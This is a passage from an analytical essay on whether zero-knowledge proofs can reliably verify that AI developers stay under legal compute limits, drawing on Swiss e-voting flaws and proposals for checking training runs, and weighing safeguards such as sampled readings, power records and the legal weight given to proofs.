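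The same researchers then found a fault in how the software computed the random challenge. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, explains that the fault let a dishonest server prove a false decryption, for example one that turned valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count. Haines, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in a fuller paper with the same title, traced the failures to mistaken implementations of cryptographic components. The faults undermined both checks that Swiss rules required, a voter's check on her own vote and the public's check on the count.

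Swiss Post shelved the system, and the government temporarily gave up its plan to make electronic voting a regular option alongside postal and in-person voting, according to Swissinfo's *Government to run audit on Swiss Post e-voting system*. The government kept the requirement for cryptographic proofs and added conditions. Since 1 July 2022, cantons have been allowed to use only completely verifiable systems that independent experts have examined, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-voting* (2022). Under the *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting*, the Chancellery commissions the experts, who examine the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its operation, and the defences against intruders.

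Swiss Post published the source code and documentation of its new system in 2021. It also paid outsiders for finding bugs and invited them to try to break in. The first official examination reported "significant" progress in April 2022, according to Rutz's *E-voting* (2022). Adamiste completed a compliance report, *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (2023), on 16 June 2023 and updated it in November, after one failure to meet the rules had been corrected. That failure may still have been open when online voting resumed on 18 June. A canton can ask for an exception for such a failure if the remaining risk is low enough and the canton justifies the exception, describes other safeguards and announces how it will fix the problem, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Catalogue of measures by the Confederation and cantons* (2023).

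The government also limited the damage that an undiscovered fault could do. It licensed three cantons, Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau, to offer online voting to a limited part of the electorate until 18 May 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council approves resumption of online voting trials* (2023). Graubünden later became the fourth. According to Swiss Post, the first vote with full verifiability was on 22 October 2023.

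Just over four years passed between the first disclosure and the first vote on the new system. Switzerland could wait because everyone could still vote on paper. If a compute regulator had to withdraw a faulty circuit for that long, it would need another way to check totals, or it would again have to trust the totals companies reported.

### What the compute-verification proposals assume

Researchers who design checks on AI computing disagree about how soon zero-knowledge proofs will be useful, and they pay unequal attention to bugs.

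The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* in 2026. The paper proposes a way for rival states such as the United States and China to check each other's AI computation. Devices would copy the traffic on a data centre's network cables and send only hashes to the verifying state, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifying state would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would feed the matching data into a small, isolated cluster inside the data centre. The cluster would contain one computer system from the operator's side, one from the verifying state and one from a third party. All three would repeat the computation, and a result would leave the cluster only if they agreed.

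Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback in this plan, to be adopted if they mature and become the better choice. The main plan already requires several systems because any one party's hardware or software may be faulty or malicious. Cankaya also doubts that a total is the right thing to verify, because a figure for all training operations gives little information about what the chips were doing. This is a fair objection to basing a treaty on a threshold proof, but it matters less for the existing laws, which are written in terms of such totals.

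A more optimistic proposal came out in June 2026. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe a way to verify a whole training run with a zkVM:

1. Before training, the company publishes a hash that covers its training plan, its dataset and the model's starting weights.
2. During training, its GPUs publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, and a device that the auditor controls hashes the messages between machines.
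3. The auditor picks steps and individual numbers at random. The company reruns that part of the work and proves in the zkVM that the results match the published hashes.
4. Each proof also carries a running count of operations and fails if the count exceeds a maximum that the company declared at the start.

This design calculates the operations from the training plan, so it does not need trustworthy counters in the chips. It also covers one model's training, as the laws do, and leaves out work for customers. So far it excludes reinforcement learning after the main training, models that send each word to only some of their parts, and training across several sites. The American state laws count later reinforcement learning towards the total, so a correct proof under this design could still omit operations that the laws include.

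Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the design to add 2–10% to the cost of training and a prototype to take about 36 months. They list thirteen open problems and consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the calculation that adjusts a model's weights, for a model with at least a million parameters in the number format GPUs use. Nobody has done this, and if it turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

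The result is called "detection-grade" because the auditor checks only a sample of the steps. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4 in 100,000. A single false step in a run of 100,000 would go undetected 99% of the time. This matters less for a compute limit, because one step uses a tiny part of the total.

The paper estimates the chance that a false record gets through by adding up the ways it could happen, including a forged zkVM proof. It treats the chance of forgery as tiny, which is reasonable for the cryptography, but for a company that knows of a missing constraint the chance is 1. The paper's reference zkVM is RISC Zero, whose circuit could confuse two registers until 2025, and the design adds eight special-purpose circuits for arithmetic and hashing. The paper discusses software bugs only in a tool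 that would convert training code into the published plan, and argues that a bug there could make an honest company's proof fail but could not help a dishonest one. That argument doesn't extend to the eight circuits, where a missing constraint would help only a dishonest company.

The running count itself could wrap around. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Over 100,000 steps, that is 3.8 × 10²⁰ per step, about 20 times what a 64-bit integer can hold. A 64-bit variable counting single operations would therefore lose most of the total at the first step. A wider variable or a larger unit prevents this, but the paper does not specify either.

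Other assessments focus on feasibility and the amount of computation required. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four vendors offers zero-knowledge proofs of inference, the ordinary use of a trained model. It rates the method as needing research because the proofs take far too much computation, though it treats the underlying cryptography as well established. A threshold proof would avoid most of this computation because it covers only signatures, a sum and a comparison. Its correctness is therefore a more important question than the computation it requires.

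*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led group, judges that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but probably could after five years of serious effort. It would rely mainly on purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have inspected. It treats every verification tool as imperfect and recommends combining tools that cover one another's weaknesses. An appendix adds that reliable digital checks usually require examining the whole stack of hardware and software, and the faults in Liquid's cache and Dusk's verifier support this point.

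### How far the evidence supports reliance

A compute regulator would start with several advantages over a blockchain. The arithmetic in a threshold circuit is short enough for one person to read, and its soundness theorem fits in a few lines. The regulator would own the circuit, know every prover by name, and be able to check every proof in full and replace a faulty circuit quickly. Above all, a proof that can be forged only by exploiting a rare flaw is better than the present alternative, a company's own declaration, which anybody can falsify.

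That comparison holds only while the regulator keeps its other checks. If the regulator stops inspecting companies because it has proofs, a fault in the circuit could leave it worse off than it would be with declarations.

Secrecy gives the chip owner an advantage that the Liquid thieves lacked, because a false total involves no withdrawal that a count of reserves could reveal. The owner can use the flaw once a year, in a submission that looks like everyone else's.

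Rewards for reporting flaws would probably not persuade a dishonest company to report one. Aztec paid $450,000 for a critical flaw, whereas the European fine of 3% of turnover would come to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. A reward could still attract outsiders, who gain nothing from a false total. The regulator would have to publish the circuit for them to examine, as Switzerland published its voting software, but the companies would already have a copy.

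The company also benefits as time passes. After Orchard, a regulator should expect that somebody will eventually find a fault in a circuit it has already relied on, and should plan how to recheck the old proofs.

### Safeguards, and what they reveal

#### A second verifier and a second circuit

A second verifier program reveals nothing more about the company, because both programs read the same proof. It would catch a fault like Dusk's but not a missing constraint.

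The regulator could guard against missing constraints by commissioning two circuits from separate teams and requiring a proof from each. A dishonest company would need a usable flaw in both. If each circuit had a 1 in 10 chance of containing one, the chance that both did would be 1 in 100, provided the flaws were independent. They would not be fully independent if both teams used the same signature library, or if both worked from the same specification and it omitted a range check. The company would do the proving work twice and would face a slightly higher risk that a flaw in one of the circuits leaked its readings.

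#### Retained readings

After a repair, companies could prove old totals again from their retained readings. At about 100 bytes per chip for the reading, signature and serial number, a million chips would need only 100 megabytes of storage per period. Keeping the evidence for a full training run would take far more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 takes about 810 gigabytes, and copies from 100 steps take 81 terabytes.

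When the company submits the proof, it should also give the regulator a hash of all the readings, so that it cannot replace them later. The hash does not ensure that the company keeps the readings, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat a missing record as a failed check and do not let the auditor pick another sample instead. A compute rule would need to treat missing readings the same way.

If the company keeps its readings, the regulator can rerun the check after a bug is discovered. A company that exploits a flaw this year has to expect the regulator to repeat the check with better software in five years. Cankaya makes this argument for stored network traffic, where a cheater would have to anticipate every method that future software might use. The privacy risk is small because the readings stay with the company, although a hacker could steal them.

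#### Opening a sample

After the company has submitted its hash, the regulator could also pick some chips at random and ask to see their signed readings. Officials would check the signatures with ordinary software, outside the circuit. The sample may include a false reading, and its average, multiplied by the number of chips, gives an estimate of the true total.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with similar workloads and the regulator opens 100. If the readings typically differ from the average by half its value, the estimate will be accurate to about 5%.

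| True total | How the company falsifies it | Chance that the sample includes a false reading | Estimate from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice the limit | replaces 5,000 readings with 0 | almost certain | close to the limit |
| twice the limit | enters one large negative reading | 1% | about twice the limit |
| 5% over | replaces 476 readings with 0 | over 99% | close to the limit |
| 5% over | enters one large negative reading | 1% | too close to call |

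A company far over the limit fails one test or the other. Only the company in the last row is likely to escape detection, and only if the counters lack a range check. Range checks are valuable even when the rest of the circuit is doubtful, because they force a cheating company to falsify many readings. The sample would also expose honest readings that wrapped in the BabyBear field, since a typical reading multiplied by 1,000 is three times the limit.

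The sample works less well if a few busy chips do most of the computation, because it may miss them. It also can't include chips that the company never registered.

The main drawback is that the estimate reveals roughly what the proof was supposed to hide. With 100 readings, the regulator would know the company's total to within about 5%, a figure competitors would find valuable if it leaked. An outside auditor could instead examine the sample and report only whether it was consistent with the proof. Illinois already requires its largest developers to have a yearly independent audit, so an auditor would already be available. Alternatively, the company could put the sample into an isolated room like the one Cankaya proposes, where the computers release only a yes or no. Even that answer reveals a little, and a malicious machine could leak one bit by deliberately failing, so Cankaya would limit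 the number of failures allowed before an investigation starts.

#### Electricity and network records

Electricity records are useful because they do not depend on the circuit. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A total of 10²⁴ operations then takes about 194 megawatt-hours, and three times as many operations take 583. An electricity meter would show that difference, but not an excess of 5%, because cooling, idle chips and other work also use power. High consumption would justify questions but would not prove a violation. The company would have to reveal how busy each site was, which its electricity supplier already knows.

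Network records can be more specific. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the machines exchange messages at every training step, so the auditor can compare the number of exchanges with the number of steps the company declared, without any cryptographic proof. The monitoring devices capture only traffic between machines, not between chips inside one machine. They can send out only hashes and counts, but the company must let an outsider attach equipment to its most sensitive network.

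#### Expiry dates

A circuit's approval could expire on a set date, as a Swiss canton's licence for online voting does, and the regulator would renew it only after a new examination with current tools. With annual renewal, a circuit like Orchard's would have had three or four further reviews before the flaw came to light, though they might not have found it.

Expiry should trigger a review, but not automatically a rewrite, because new code brings new faults. The Liquid thieves appear to have used a flaw that a repair had introduced a month earlier. When the regulator does change a circuit, it should ask companies to re-prove their recent totals with the new one. This takes computing time but reveals nothing more than the first proof did.

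### A filter, evidence or a conclusive finding

These safeguards matter only if the law lets officials act on them. No court seems to have had to rule on a threshold proof, so a legislature would have to decide how much legal weight an accepted proof has. The law could let officials use proofs to choose whom to inspect, treat proofs as evidence that other evidence can outweigh, or treat them as conclusive.

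Suppose 40 companies are subject to a limit, four are over it, and the regulator can afford eight inspections a year, each of which finds the true total. In one scenario a single violator knows a flaw in the circuit, and in the other all four do. Violators who don't know the flaw cannot produce a proof. The table gives the number of violators that the regulator would find on average:

| Use of the proof | One violator knows the flaw | All four know it |
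|---|---|---|
| no proofs, eight random inspections | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| filter: inspect the companies without a proof, then others at random | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| conclusive: inspect only the companies without a proof | 3 | 0 |

As a filter, the proof does no worse than random inspection even when every violator can forge it. The company with the flaw benefits somewhat, because its chance of inspection falls from 8 in 40 (20%) to 5 in 37 (about 14%). Cankaya cites a standard condition for deterring a cheater who wants to stay hidden: the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain. The penalty would therefore have to be more than 7.4 times the gain under the filter, compared with 5 times under random inspection. Raising the penalty, or reserving more inspections for companies with accepted proofs, would offset the lower chance of inspection.

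When proofs are used as a filter, a missing proof should lead to an inspection, not directly to a fine, because a completeness fault may prevent an honest company from producing one. In the design for whole training runs, hardware errors alone could cause mismatches, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent calculation errors in a large run. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, and would deter nobody if companies could explain away every violation as a fault. The remedy is to agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or deceit.

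An accepted proof could create a presumption that the company is under the limit. Officials would need a specific reason, such as high electricity use or a report from an employee, before they could demand the readings. This protects honest companies from open-ended searches. It also gives the company a fair chance to explain itself, because the retained witness can help distinguish an accident from fraud. If honest readings wrapped around because the field was too small, the designer made a mistake, but if the witness contains an 86 for a 4-bit counter, which can hold at most 15, somebody altered it on purpose.

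A false proof would do less harm in the European Union, where the Commission can regulate a model even if it falls below the threshold, than in the three American states, where it could let a developer avoid every duty the law places on frontier developers. Courts in those states should therefore be slower to accept a proof without supporting evidence.

If the law treated a proof as conclusive, companies would have certainty and the most privacy, since the regulator could never ask for the readings behind it. But a company that used a missing constraint to prove a false total would also be legally exempt. The regulator would have to be sure of everything in the trusted base, including the chips' counters, which are not reliable on today's chips. The evidence so far does not justify that confidence. A more cautious law could bar a company from later disowning its figures while leaving the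 regulator free to question them.

Even a law that doesn't treat a proof as conclusive can make it so by accident, if it sets a deadline for reopening old cases. If the regulator has three years and a flaw takes four to surface, as Orchard's did, a company that used the flaw in the first month would be safe by the time anyone discovered it. The period for reopening a total, and for keeping the readings behind it, should therefore be several years longer than Orchard's flaw took to surface.
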